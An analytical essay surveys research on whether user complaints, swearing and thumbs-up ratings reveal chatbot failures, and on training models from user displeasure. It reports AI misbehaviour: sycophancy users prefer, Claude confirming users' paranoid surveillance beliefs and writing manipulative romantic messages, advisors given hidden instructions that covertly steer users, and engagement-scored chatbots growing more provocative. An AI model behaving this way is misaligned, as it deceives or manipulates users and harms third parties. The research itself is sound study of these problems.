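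In the revision, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of 10,000 conversations when deciding whether there was a failure and whether it was visible. This overstates their agreement about the conversations themselves, because both models judged from the same short report instead of reading the conversations. The report pooled signals that three models had tagged earlier, which removed much of the disagreement about what had happened. When the two models judged the conversations directly, they agreed on 86%, and kappa fell from 0.84 to 0.62. Neither figure shows whether the users would have agreed with the models.

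Some users who don't complain may not have been bothered by the failure. In one case, a teacher asked for 75-word directions for a colleague running the first meeting of a school's professional learning group. The model wrote generic instructions and exceeded the word limit. An AI check also flagged the response for not asking about grade level or subject. The teacher may have been annoyed, or may have trimmed a sentence and used the rest. An annotator strict enough to count such cases will find many failures that users never mention, partly because some of those users got what they needed.

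### Conversations with only one message

When a user sends one message and leaves, the log has no later message in which they could object to the answer, so any failure in that conversation is invisible by definition. In conversations of several turns, 54.7% of failures were invisible.

About two thirds of the invisible failures occurred in single-message conversations. Failures with an overt sign all occurred in conversations of several turns, where they made up 45.3% of failures. They made up 22% of failures overall, so conversations of several turns contained about 49% of all failures (0.22 / 0.453). The other 51% occurred in single-message conversations and were all invisible, out of the 78% that were invisible overall.

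The 78% figure suits a company that wants to know what share of failures it would miss by waiting for complaints, because it would miss any failure followed by silence, whatever the reason for the silence. Potts and Sudhof also point out that single-message conversations matter because they make up 63% of the revised sample. The 54.7% figure is closer to how often people put up with a failure while they are still talking to the model.

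### Newer models

Potts and Sudhof distinguish capability failures, where the model doesn't know enough, from interactional failures, where it handles the conversation badly, for instance by guessing what the teacher wanted instead of asking. In the March version, they estimate that 94% of the interactional failures would persist in a more capable model.

The estimate is based on one AI model's judgments of 1,038 conversations. The model classified 4% of the failures as ones that would "definitely" persist and 90% as ones that "probably" would. The paper also reports the figure inconsistently. The abstract applies it to interactional failures, the main text applies it to all failures, and the discussion of limitations gives it as 93%.

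In the revision, Potts and Sudhof ran a better test. They had four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer the requests from 2,000 single-message conversations, and the failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%. The forecast that nearly all failures would persist therefore looks much too pessimistic, though the test doesn't refute it outright. It left out longer conversations, where interactional failures have more chance to develop, and the annotator was grading its own answers and those of comparable models.

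The habits behind the forecast persisted more than the failures did, apparently because newer models still guess what users want but guess correctly more often. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered without clarifying the request in 39.5% of the conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still did so in 21.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave people more than they had asked for in 27.9%, up from 17.2% for the older models.

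Potts and Sudhof also report that the great majority of the remaining failures were invisible. This result was almost inevitable because no user saw the new answers. How often users object to current models' mistakes is still unknown.

### Disagreeing with a machine

People may also object less to an AI than they would to a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, and it persuaded them more.

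In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people, and many thought it had either no real opinions or fixed ones, so arguing with it seemed pointless. The disagreements were about matters of taste, and someone who needs the right train time has more reason to persist. Still, silence after an AI's answer is probably weaker evidence of agreement than silence after a person's.

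### Flattery

Users may not notice the failures described so far, or may not bother to complain about them. They may even enjoy sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering people at the expense of accuracy.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared sycophantic answers with more neutral ones in two experiments, one with hypothetical situations and one with live conversations. Participants in both rated the quality of the sycophantic answers 9% higher on average.

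People also choose flattery after trying the alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. They picked the sycophantic AI 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. They seem to have knowingly chosen it because they felt understood, rather than for its advice.

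Users prefer affirming answers only up to a point. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) had people rate prepared answers about work and personal conflicts, which ranged from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". Participants could tell the levels apart. Their ratings of the AI's trustworthiness and competence rose from critical answers to neutral or mildly affirming ones, then fell when the answers became openly flattering. An update that adds too much praise may therefore draw complaints, as the GPT-4o update eventually did, while one that adds a little would be more likely to please users.

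The most recent of these experiments, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (November 2026), suggests that removing sycophancy annoys people. Participants held discussions with an ordinary model, one of two sycophantic versions of it, or a version set up to be objective. On a five-point scale, the objective version scored 3.76 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the ordinary model. It also scored lowest for respect, at 3.66, against 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. Extra flattery did not raise satisfaction above the ordinary model's level, perhaps because ordinary models are already agreeable.

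A company that made its model less sycophantic could thus see more frustration after an improvement, or it might see no change in its logs. Participants exchanged about as many messages with the objective version (3.57 per discussion) as with the most sycophantic one (3.28), so message counts showed little of the difference that appeared when the researchers asked for ratings.

### How Claude's users rated harmful conversations

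The flattery in these experiments was mostly harmless. Anthropic's study of potentially disempowering Claude conversations covers cases where agreement could do real damage. Anthropic estimates that about one conversation in 1,300 has severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, one in 2,100 to distort their value judgements, and one in 6,000 to lead to actions that don't reflect their own values.

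In one group of conversations with severe potential to distort users' beliefs, users told Claude that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were watching them. Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Users asked whether they were crazy, took each answer as further evidence and built a larger theory on it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that users in such conversations rarely tested their beliefs against reality. Users also rarely pushed back when they asked Claude for moral verdicts, and did so somewhat more often when it told them what to do.

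Potentially disempowering conversations had higher thumbs-up rates in every topic the researchers checked. But the researchers grouped moderate cases with severe ones, so these rates don't isolate the conversations with the greatest potential for harm. Where harm seems to have happened, approval stayed high among users who had adopted false beliefs, most of whom kept believing them, but fell among users who had acted against their own values. These ratings probably exclude users who sent a disastrous message and never came back to say so.

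These ratings have two other weaknesses. They come only from people who chose to click a button, and Anthropic expects people to rate very good and very bad conversations disproportionately often. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated it if Claude had disagreed with them.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. Those whose AI promoted the conspiracy found the AI more informative and more collaborative, and reported greater trust in AI, than those whose AI debunked it. Later corrections undid the effect on beliefs, but a person who never receives a correction has no reason to complain.

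### Covert influence

Hidden steering is a clearer test because users would presumably object if they knew about it. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment with 233 participants that Sabour, Liu and colleagues published in September. Participants rated four options for a financial or emotional decision, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend, before and after consulting an AI advisor. One advisor was neutral. Two others had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option, and one of these also used established influence tactics.

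The hidden instruction multiplied people's odds of preferring the worse option by roughly five to eight. Yet between 76% and 87% of participants called the misaligned advisors helpful.

Those ratings contain some information, though they look alarming. In the financial decisions, 2.5% of people did not call the neutral advisor helpful, compared with 13.2% and 21.1% for the two misaligned advisors. In the emotional decisions, the share was already 12.8% for the neutral advisor, and only slightly higher, at 13.5%, for one of the misaligned advisors.

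Whether a company could detect this depends on how many ratings it collects. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot begins to steer users in 1% of its conversations, and that the share of unhelpful ratings in those conversations rises from 2.5% to 13.2%. The overall share would rise by only 0.107 percentage points. By the same formula as for daily hostility, the company would need about 190,000 ratings for that rise to equal three standard errors. At 1,000 ratings a day, collecting them would take more than six months.

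Advertising may be even harder to spot. In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, Tang and Shin (2026) argue from their own study that most people wouldn't recognise undisclosed advertising in a chatbot's answers. Many participants said the AI had influenced their decisions, but most people would have a reason to object only if they knew that somebody had paid for the answer.

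Hidden influence can have very little effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had shifted opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. The AI in the PNAS experiment had much more effect, possibly because people had asked for advice on the same decision it was meant to influence.

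### From broken code to harm to other people

The table ranks six kinds of failure by how likely users are to notice and mind them, from most to least. No study has compared all six, so the ranking combines results from different settings with some reasoning.

| Failure | Does the user notice? | Does the user mind? | Basis for the placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken code | Usually, on running it | Yes | Evidence from logs |
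| Ignored instructions | Often, on checking the result | Yes | Logs, but argument for ranking it second |
| Confident error | Only with outside knowledge or a later check | Yes, once they know | Mostly argument, some evidence from logs |
| Flattery | When it is strong | Often not | Experiments |
| Covert influence | Rarely | Probably, if they find out | One close experiment, plus argument |
| Harm to third parties | Sometimes | Often not | Argument and a few cases |

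Good evidence supports placing broken code at the top of a ranking of failures by how likely users are to complain. Of the ten most common subjects in Potts and Sudhof's revised sample, software development had the strongest association with visible failures. They suggest this is because mistakes in code are easy to verify and programmers are inclined to talk back. This applies only to code that visibly breaks. Developers in the SWE-chat sessions didn't push back more when the agent had written nearly all the code, although that code contained more security weaknesses. A security hole in a program that runs well belongs lower in the ranking, with the confident errors.

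Ignored instructions were the most common cause of pushback in Tang and colleagues' coding sessions. This shows that developers mind them, but not whether developers notice a larger or smaller share of them than of other faults. Ignored instructions rank second here because a crash is hard to overlook, while an ignored instruction can go unnoticed. For example, the teacher who asked for 75 words would have had to count them to check the length.

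Users may not notice a confident error because they often ask about things they don't know. In another WildChat conversation, a user asked whether a new employee in Stockholm would be entitled to parental leave. The model said that the employee generally would be, and the AI check flagged the omission of a minimum period of employment. The user probably didn't know about such a condition, since someone who did would have had much less need to ask. Confident errors were also among the three most common patterns of invisible failure in the revised study, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the confidence trap includes only errors that the user accepted.

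The order of flattery and covert influence is the least certain part of the table. Flattery is placed higher because users who dislike it can see it in the reply, whereas a biased recommendation can look exactly like an honest one. Ratings alone would reverse the order, because mild flattery raised them and covert steering reduced them. The PNAS experiment probably made steering easier to catch than it would be in practice, because one of its inferior options was a product that didn't exist, which a careful shopper could discover. No shopper could tell just by reading an answer that it favored the slightly worse of two decent fitness trackers.

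Harm to third parties may draw no complaint because the injured person isn't in the conversation. Sometimes the user wants the harm, like the ChatGPT user in Sheahan's study who was trying to make a girl cry. Such a user will thank a model that helps and may abuse one that refuses, so hostility could even be a sign that the model acted correctly.

More often, the user probably means no harm. In the Claude conversations, potentially distorted beliefs were most often about what other people were thinking. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side of the story, and in some conversations it wrote romantic messages with timing instructions and manipulation tactics. The partner or recipient might have objected, but had no way to give Anthropic a thumbs-down. There is even less evidence on deliberate harm, because Sharma, McCain and colleagues excluded from their analysis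 conversations in which the user showed malicious intent.

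## Hostility that the model did not cause, and what hostility does to answers

Many users stay friendly through a failure, and others are hostile when nothing has failed. To use insults as evidence about a model, a company needs to know how often users would have typed them even if the model had not failed.

### Abuse for its own sake

People were insulting chatbots long before language models existed. De Angeli and Brahnam (2008), in *I hate you! Disinhibition with virtual partners*, examined how people talked to a chatterbot, an early conversation program. The conversations included verbal abuse, talk about sex, and curious attempts to test how clever the program was. De Angeli and Brahnam suggest that people treat a talking computer as "something not quite an object yet not quite human".

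*Let's Change the Subject* (2019) searched 600,000 conversations with US customers for abusive keywords and found abuse in about 5%, most of it sexually explicit. It also cites earlier figures of 11%, from De Angeli and Brahnam, and 30%. These figures can't show a trend, because they come from different systems and probably from different definitions of abuse.

Even practical tools attract sexually explicit messages. Nextgov's *We Tested Bots Like Siri and Alexa* (2017) quotes the head of Robin Labs, whose bot helped truckers and cab drivers find routes, saying that 5% of its interactions were sexually explicit. The article's writer also recalls that harassing Siri was a fad at college, where friends who had no complaint about it called it names and laughed at its replies. But the writer's cousin answered Alexa with a crude sexual insult because it had played the wrong song, so sexual language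 doesn't rule out a failure. Boredom presumably plays a part too, though a log doesn't show whether a user is bored or showing off to friends.

*ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) is the most detailed study of this kind. Gender studies students labeled messages to three systems, collected between 2002 and 2020. The systems were a social chatbot on Alexa, a version of the imitation psychotherapist ELIZA, and CarbonBot, which tried to persuade people to offset the carbon emissions from their flights. For CarbonBot, 6.7% of the labels were "abusive". The rates for the other two were above 20%, but the researchers had chosen those messages partly by searching for offensive words.

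About 40% of the abuse was sexual harassment and 19% was sexist. Only 12% attacked the system's intelligence, which is the kind of insult most likely to follow a bad answer. The students rated 53% of the attacks on intelligence as mild, compared with 37% of the sexual harassment and 17% of the sexist abuse. A monitor that counted only severe abuse would therefore miss many of the messages most likely to be about a failure.

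The Alexa chatbot, which had a female name and voice, received more sexual harassment and sexist abuse than ELIZA and CarbonBot, which had no gender. ELIZA and CarbonBot received more attacks on their intelligence. The systems also had different users and purposes, so the voice may not be the cause. If it is, a company could change how often users are hostile to its assistant just by changing the assistant's voice.

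Some people are more abusive than others. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* compared 40 Twitter users who had written to two well-known robots, some abusively and some not. Those who abused the robots were also abusive more often in their other tweets. The sample is tiny, but the finding is plausible, and it means that some hostile messages have more to do with the sender's general behavior than with how well the system works.

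### Insults in the opening message

A user's first message can't be a reaction to the model's answers in that conversation. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) used this fact in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* to separate hostility that users bring with them from hostility that follows an answer. They studied 777,453 English conversations from April to August 2023, mainly from Chatbot Arena, a website where people try out and compare models.

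OpenAI's moderation software flagged harassment or hate in 1.44% of first messages and 0.50% of second messages. Across individual models, the rate ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% in first messages and from 0.34% to 2.26% in messages that followed an answer. Most of the difference between models therefore came from who used them and what those people typed first. A company that compared two models by total hostility could easily blame the wrong one.

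People often pasted the same opening prompts, and when the researchers counted each prompt only once, the gap between the highest and lowest models shrank from 36-fold to 15-fold. Some opening insults may also have been about an earlier chat, for example when someone gave up on one conversation and started another. The dataset doesn't identify users, so nobody can check whether this happened.

The software also flagged a lot of text that wasn't aimed at the model, such as requests for racist jokes. Zeng and colleagues therefore compiled their own list of phrases that people use to insult, threaten or pressure a model. The list's profanity patterns matched 0.79% of messages, but when an AI judge read 78 of the matches, it found only 9 (11.5%) in which people swore at the model. If that share holds for all the matches, people swore at the model in about 0.09% of messages.

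After combining both methods and correcting for false alarms, the researchers estimate that 0.90% of messages mistreated the assistant. About half of the phrase list's genuine matches were attempts to override the model's rules or get explicit content, rather than insults. The estimate leaves out whatever both methods missed. A human reader found hostility, coercion or harmful requests in 4 of 29 messages that neither method had flagged. That sample is too small to give a rate, but it suggests the true total could be much higher. Because Chatbot Arena attracts people who want to test models, none of these figures applies directly to an ordinary chatbot.

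Attempts to override the rules were most common in first messages. Matches for insults, threats and profanity became more common as conversations went on, rising from 0.53% of second messages to 1.25% of twelfth messages in conversations with at least 12 user messages. Zeng and colleagues attribute the increase to growing frustration. That is reasonable, although most of the profanity matches were false alarms, and role-play and fiction may also become more profane as they continue.

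Insults were also more common after the model apologised. A phrase from the list followed 3.16% of apologies and 1.66% of other replies. But models mostly apologise when something has already gone wrong, and the association weakened considerably once the researchers accounted for whether the user had already been hostile. Models that apologised more often also received less hostility after their answers. Apologies that fix nothing may annoy people, and more than half of the apologies the researchers checked fixed nothing, but it would take an experiment to show whether the apologies themselves are the cause.

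### A chatbot that made mistakes on purpose

Researchers can't easily use logs to measure what share of failures provoke swearing, because they would first have to find all the failures. In an experiment, they create the failures themselves. In *The Paradoxical Role of Humanness in Aggression Toward Conversational Agents* (2023), Brendel, Hildebrandt and colleagues first had 175 people use a chatbot that worked properly, and saw no increase in frustration or aggression. Then they had 201 other people use one that made a series of errors. About 10% of users became aggressive, for example by swearing, and impulsive people were more likely to become aggressive once they were frustrated.

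This is good evidence that errors can cause hostility, but it also suggests that counting swear words is a poor way to find errors. Everyone in the second experiment encountered several errors, yet about nine in ten stayed civil, so even a perfect detector of aggression would have missed most of the people the chatbot failed. A single error would probably provoke less hostility. But the participants had no real order or refund at stake, and real customers might be angrier. The assumption that 10% of failures in the invented service turn users hostile is therefore plausible, but it may be too high.

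In both experiments, some people used a more humanlike chatbot that had a name, a gender and a picture and used emojis, according to TU Dresden's *Stupid computer!* (2024). Seeing the chatbot as human reduced frustration by making people more satisfied with the service, but it also directly increased their frustration with errors. People who became aggressive were less likely to use highly offensive words with the humanlike version. The size of that difference is very uncertain, because ten per cent of 201 is only about 20 people. A related experiment, *Who's Bad?*, found that perceived humanness had no effect on anger but made people less inclined to complain to others.

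Alan Dennis, one of Brendel's co-authors, described a similar result at a conference for a "digital human", a realistic video avatar. Fierce Network's *Holy @%$#! People swear less severely at 'digital humans,' research shows* covered the conference. This may have been a separate experiment, since TU Dresden's account of the 2023 study mentions no video. About 10% of users swore at the chatbot and about 10% at the avatar. Those who swore at the chatbot used very strong profanity, but nobody used the seven strongest words at the avatar, and people instead made milder remarks such as "you stupid thing". People who swore at the avatar were also less likely to criticise the service to others afterwards.

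If a company gives its chatbot a face, the worst swear words could disappear from its logs even though just as many people are angry about just as many errors. A smaller change might also reduce hostility without fixing the errors, such as adding a sentence to the greeting that says a human is available. Research described by QUT (2022), an Australian university, found that customers were less likely to become aggressive after a chatbot failed them if they had learned this early on.

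### How many people swear at chatbots now

The most recent large count of offensive language comes from the analytics company Searchable, which examined 8 million messages that people sent to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between September 2025 and September 2026. Users typed 19.1 offensive expressions per 10,000 words, according to *Чому не варто лаяти чат-боти та як агресія погіршує відповіді ШІ* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал.

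People volunteered these messages, and those willing to share their chats may swear more or less than everyone else. Searchable also has a commercial interest in publicity, and the staff who commented on the findings work in content and digital PR. The rate per word is hard to compare with other studies, because pasting a long document into the chat adds thousands of words without swearing. The count could also include swearing that isn't aimed at the chatbot, which was the main problem with Zeng and colleagues' profanity patterns.

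How many people swear is less clear. In *Don't get irrit-AI-ted*, a TechRadar article, Cawley (2026) reports that a third of US chatbot users "have sworn at or insulted" a model. 24 Канал, which cites that article, says that a third do so regularly, which is a much stronger claim. Swearing could still be very rare if a third of people did it at least once in the year. If everyone had 300 conversations a year and a 0.135% chance of swearing in each, or about one conversation in 740, a third of them would swear at least once.

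An earlier survey produced a much higher figure. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* reports that nearly 70% of users admitted swearing at a chatbot out of frustration. Yet 75% were satisfied with their most recent interaction, so if everyone answered both questions, at least about 45% were in both groups. Whether someone has ever sworn at a chatbot is therefore a poor guide to how well it works for them now.

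### Whether swearing makes the answers worse

Searchable also found that 31% of complaints with swearing had led to a solution by the end of the conversation, compared with 41% of calm, clear corrections. The error remained uncorrected in 35% of the cases with swearing and 24% of the calm ones. 24 Канал concludes that rudeness makes a chatbot less likely to solve the problem.

It may, but the same figures could arise if the model ignored tone. Suppose it fixes 60% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones, however the user complains. If easy problems make up 52.5% of the calm corrections, the model resolves 41% of all calm corrections. If people swear mostly about hard problems, so that easy ones make up only 27.5% of the complaints with swearing, it resolves 31% of all such complaints. The hard problems cause both the swearing and the poor results. This is likely in practice, because people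 tend to swear after several polite attempts have failed, and by then the model has fixed the easiest problems.

Clarity could also explain part of the gap, because an insult like "you useless idiot" doesn't tell the model what is wrong, as a calm, clear correction would. Angry users may also leave before the model can fix the problem. In *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents, simulated users can become dissatisfied and leave, and the agent then fails the task even if it could have finished. The best agent completed 78.6% of tasks on average, but every simulated user had some emotion, from annoyance to relief, so this result doesn't show how much anger alone matters.

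An AI company could test the effect of tone by taking real complaints, deleting only the abuse, and having the model answer both versions. If the answers were equally good, the abuse would not be making them worse.

*No Universal Courtesy* (2026) proposes a "downward spiral" in which rude prompts lead to worse answers and worse answers make users ruder. The researchers say they noticed this while using chatbots, before they ran their study. If the spiral is real, a single fault could produce a series of angry messages and bad answers, and a company that counted each one would overestimate how often the model fails without provocation.

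Several experiments have varied tone while keeping the question the same, so question difficulty can't explain any change in accuracy. In the best-known, *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) gave GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions, with openings that ranged from "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" to "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" The model answered 80.8% correctly with very polite openings and 84.8% with very rude ones, a difference of two questions.

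The advantage almost disappeared when they repeated the test in February 2026, with 82.2% for very polite prompts and 82.6% for very rude ones. A longer paper, also called *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026), then used 570 questions and added flattery and threats. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the seven tones.

| Model | Flattering | Neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
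|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8 | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5 | 70.9 | 67.0 | 64.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.1 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 71.2 |

Threats lowered GPT-5-nano's score by 11 points but slightly raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's score more than threats did, so the problem may be any long, irrelevant opening rather than hostility. Flash Lite's results also depended on the questions. It scored 8 points higher with very rude prompts than with neutral ones on the original 50 questions, but about 4 points lower on the larger set. GPT-5-nano had seemed unaffected by tone on the original questions only because it got more than 99% of them right.

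*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 1,446 questions. Rudeness reduced accuracy for two of them in some humanities subjects, but the differences mostly lost statistical significance when the researchers combined subjects. In *Does Being Rude to AI Work?* (2026), Bennett, who works for a company that sells AI monitoring tools, compared polite, neutral and hostile prompts on six models. Rude prompts appeared to save money by producing shorter answers, but much of the saving disappeared when he separated tone from instructions to be brief.

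Together, these experiments don't support a general rule that rudeness helps or harms answers. They mostly used small or old models, and current ones may behave differently. They also differ from the situation that Searchable examined, because the rude sentence comes before a clear exam question and doesn't follow a bad answer.

*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer comparison. It tested AI agents that handled bookings and other customer requests for simulated users. Some users stayed cooperative, while others grew impatient when the agent failed or took too long, and became abusive, made threats or demanded that it hurry. The agents completed fewer tasks for the impatient users, although other difficult behaviour did more harm. Missing details can't explain the difference, because the researchers checked that both kinds of user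 supplied all the information the agent needed. The agents also apologised much more to the impatient users, which got in the way of the task. If deployed models do this too, it would partly explain why Zeng and colleagues found apologies and hostility together.

So anger can probably make an agent perform somewhat worse, but the evidence comes from 2025 models and artificial anger. Nobody has shown that anger explains the 10-point gap in Searchable's data.

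### Whether ChatGPT insults people back

Tantucci and Culpeper's *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* (2026), from Lancaster University, attracted news coverage for finding that ChatGPT can return abuse. The researchers used transcripts of five real arguments over parking spaces that people had filmed and posted on YouTube. At each step, they gave GPT-4o the argument so far and asked for the most plausible response from one of the people in it.

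GPT-4o was less rude overall than the real people and swore less, but it used sarcasm or other indirect rudeness in about 27% of its turns, compared with 9% of theirs. Its replies became ruder as the arguments went on, and some contained insults or threats, including a threat to scratch somebody's car with a key. Tantucci and Culpeper conclude that a hostile conversation can gradually override a model's safeguards.

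The model was writing lines for a person in a car park and nobody insulted it, so the design doesn't show that ChatGPT retaliates when a user insults it. As the real people grew angrier, a ruder line became a more accurate prediction of what somebody would say next. Desmarais also reports in *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds* that OpenAI told Euronews the model was old and no longer available in ChatGPT.

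Quan and Chen (2025), cited by Tantucci and Culpeper, found that ChatGPT responded to impolite prompts in a less engaged way, without being clearly rude itself. This finding is more relevant to ordinary users. A less engaged reply could further annoy a user who is already angry, and it would be much harder to find in a log than an insult.

### When some users swear more than others

Searchable found differences in swearing by sex, age, education and US state. Nevada had the highest rate, at 22.7 offensive expressions per 10,000 words, about 19% above the average. The ranking means little, because chance or a few volunteers who swear heavily could put a state first. But if groups of users do differ, a monitor that counts swear words will detect failures sooner for some groups than for others.

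Splitting the invented service's 100,000 daily conversations equally between two groups of users shows how large this effect could be. The model fails both groups equally often, but the first group is three times as likely to turn hostile, whether or not the model fails. Users in the first group turn hostile in 15% of conversations with a failure and 0.75% of those without one, compared with 5% and 0.25% in the second group. The service still has 690 hostile conversations a day, and the alarm still goes off when there are 79 more than usual.

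Suppose that a new fault affects 1,000 conversations in one group. If it affects the first group, it adds about 142 hostile conversations and sets off the alarm. If it affects the quieter group, it adds about 48, and on most days nobody investigates. The company would probably fix the fault only if it affected the group that swears more, even though it is equally common in both cases.

Monitoring the groups separately largely solves this problem. The quieter group normally has only about 170 hostile conversations a day, and that number varies less by chance, so 39 extra are enough to trigger an alarm set at three standard errors. An increase of 48 would usually trigger it. Splitting users into groups always causes some more false alarms, and the company may not know its users' age or education, or have a good reason to ask. It could instead group people by country, language or product, or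 compare regular users with their own past behaviour.

Separate counts would also prevent some of the false alarms that a change in the mix of users can cause, and so would counting opening messages separately. If hostility rises in first messages but not in later ones, the most likely explanation is that different people are using the model or that something outside the conversation has annoyed them. If it rises only after the model has answered, the answers are a more likely cause. The company should still read some of the hostile opening messages, since they may be about an earlier chat.

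## What happens when models are trained on user displeasure

A company can use complaints both to find a model's faults and to train the model to give fewer answers that annoy people. This training is cheap because users provide the feedback for free, but it makes a later fall in complaints harder to interpret.

### From a complaint to a training signal

Suppose a man asks a model for the time of the last Sunday train and gets the weekday time, 23:40. He then asks the same question in other words. Software, usually another language model, classifies his messages as positive, neutral or negative, and it labels this one negative because he is repeating his question. The training program applies that label to the answer just before his message and adjusts the model to make 23:40 a less likely reply. If he had written "perfect, thanks", the program would have made 23:40 more likely.

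In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) turned the labels into rewards of 1 for positive, 0 for neutral and −0.1 for negative. In one version of their method, each adjustment to the model is the reward multiplied by the gradient of log P(answer | conversation), the direction that makes the answer more probable. They shrank the penalty as an answer became less probable, because the logarithm falls without limit as a probability approaches zero.

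A negative label marks an answer as bad without identifying the right one. Suppose a model asked for a time gives two wrong answers, 23:40 with a probability of 60% and Saturday's time with 30%, and the correct time with 10%. Penalizing 23:40 moves some of its probability to the other two answers, and the more likely one gains more. In a simplified calculation with one full-strength penalty, the two wrong times end up at about 44% each and the correct one at 12%.

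The man's complaint about the weekday timetable contained some of the missing information, which a bare "negative" label discards. If he had left after the first wrong answer, there would have been no next message to label, so the model learns nothing from a failure when users leave without replying.

### How good the labels are

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested the approach on conversations from WildChat and Chatbot Arena. They used four kinds of negative feedback from earlier work by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, in which the user rephrases the request, says the answer is wrong, says it is wrong and explains how to fix it, or asks for something missing, such as a label on a chart's axis.

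The researchers labelled 109 conversations by hand, and two of them independently labelled about half of these. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 on whether it was positive, negative or neither, and 0.60 when they also had to choose between the four kinds of negative feedback. This agreement is substantial, and higher than the experts reached on frustrated callers.

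GPT-4o-mini did much worse. When it labelled whole conversations, it found only 35.9% of the messages that contained feedback, and only 61.1% of the messages it flagged contained any. A stronger model might do better, but a company that trained on labels like these would often adjust its model in response to messages that contained no feedback.

Training a model towards answers that users praised can reward it for complying with improper requests, even when the praise is correctly labelled. Liu and colleagues scored 6,000 user messages for toxicity and found that requests whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When they read the messages, they found that users tended to thank the model for complying with improper requests. In Chatbot Arena, some users praised the model to encourage it to keep breaking its rules. Complaints seemed less affected by this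 problem, because refusals made up less than 3% of replies and were about as common before complaints as before other messages.

The researchers then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. One method trained them towards praised answers and away from criticised ones. The other methods trained them to imitate new answers written by GPT-4o-mini, in some cases after it had read the user's complaint. The table shows the results with WildChat data on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and WildBench, which has longer, harder requests from real users. Higher scores are better.

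| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Towards praise, away from criticism | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written after reading the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

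Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating a better model, since training on that model's answers to random requests was enough to produce it. Using the complaints helped on the short questions but hurt both models on WildBench, including with the Chatbot Arena data. Liu and colleagues suggest that the WildBench requests are already clear, and that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes follows clear instructions less closely.

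### Two earlier experiments, from 2023 and 2024

The choice of signal can matter more than the accuracy of the labels. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), Pang, Roller and colleagues used 3.1 million replies by BlenderBot, a Meta chatbot that talked to the public in 2022 and early 2023. They trained a classifier to predict how users would react to a reply, had the chatbot draft 20 replies at a time, and kept the one with the highest predicted score.

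When the score was the chance that the user would write back at all, the share of controversial replies rose from 17% to 24.5% and the share of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. The researchers suspect that provoking people is a good way to get another message from them. When the score was instead the chance of a joyful message of at least five words, controversial replies halved to 8.5%. Human raters preferred this version's replies to the original chatbot's, but they did not prefer those from the version scored on whether users wrote back. Pang and colleagues warn, however, that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as a user's anger about an injustice.

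Chen and colleagues used the labels to retrain a model repeatedly while people were using it. In their game, a person described some of ten abstract shapes and the model had to select the right ones within 20 turns. After each round of games, an untrained copy of the same small model labelled the human players' messages, and the researchers retrained the model playing the game on the results. Over six rounds, its success rate rose from 31% to 82%. The researchers also tested the original model again in the last round, and it won only 33% of its games, so the players' growing experience can't explain the gain.

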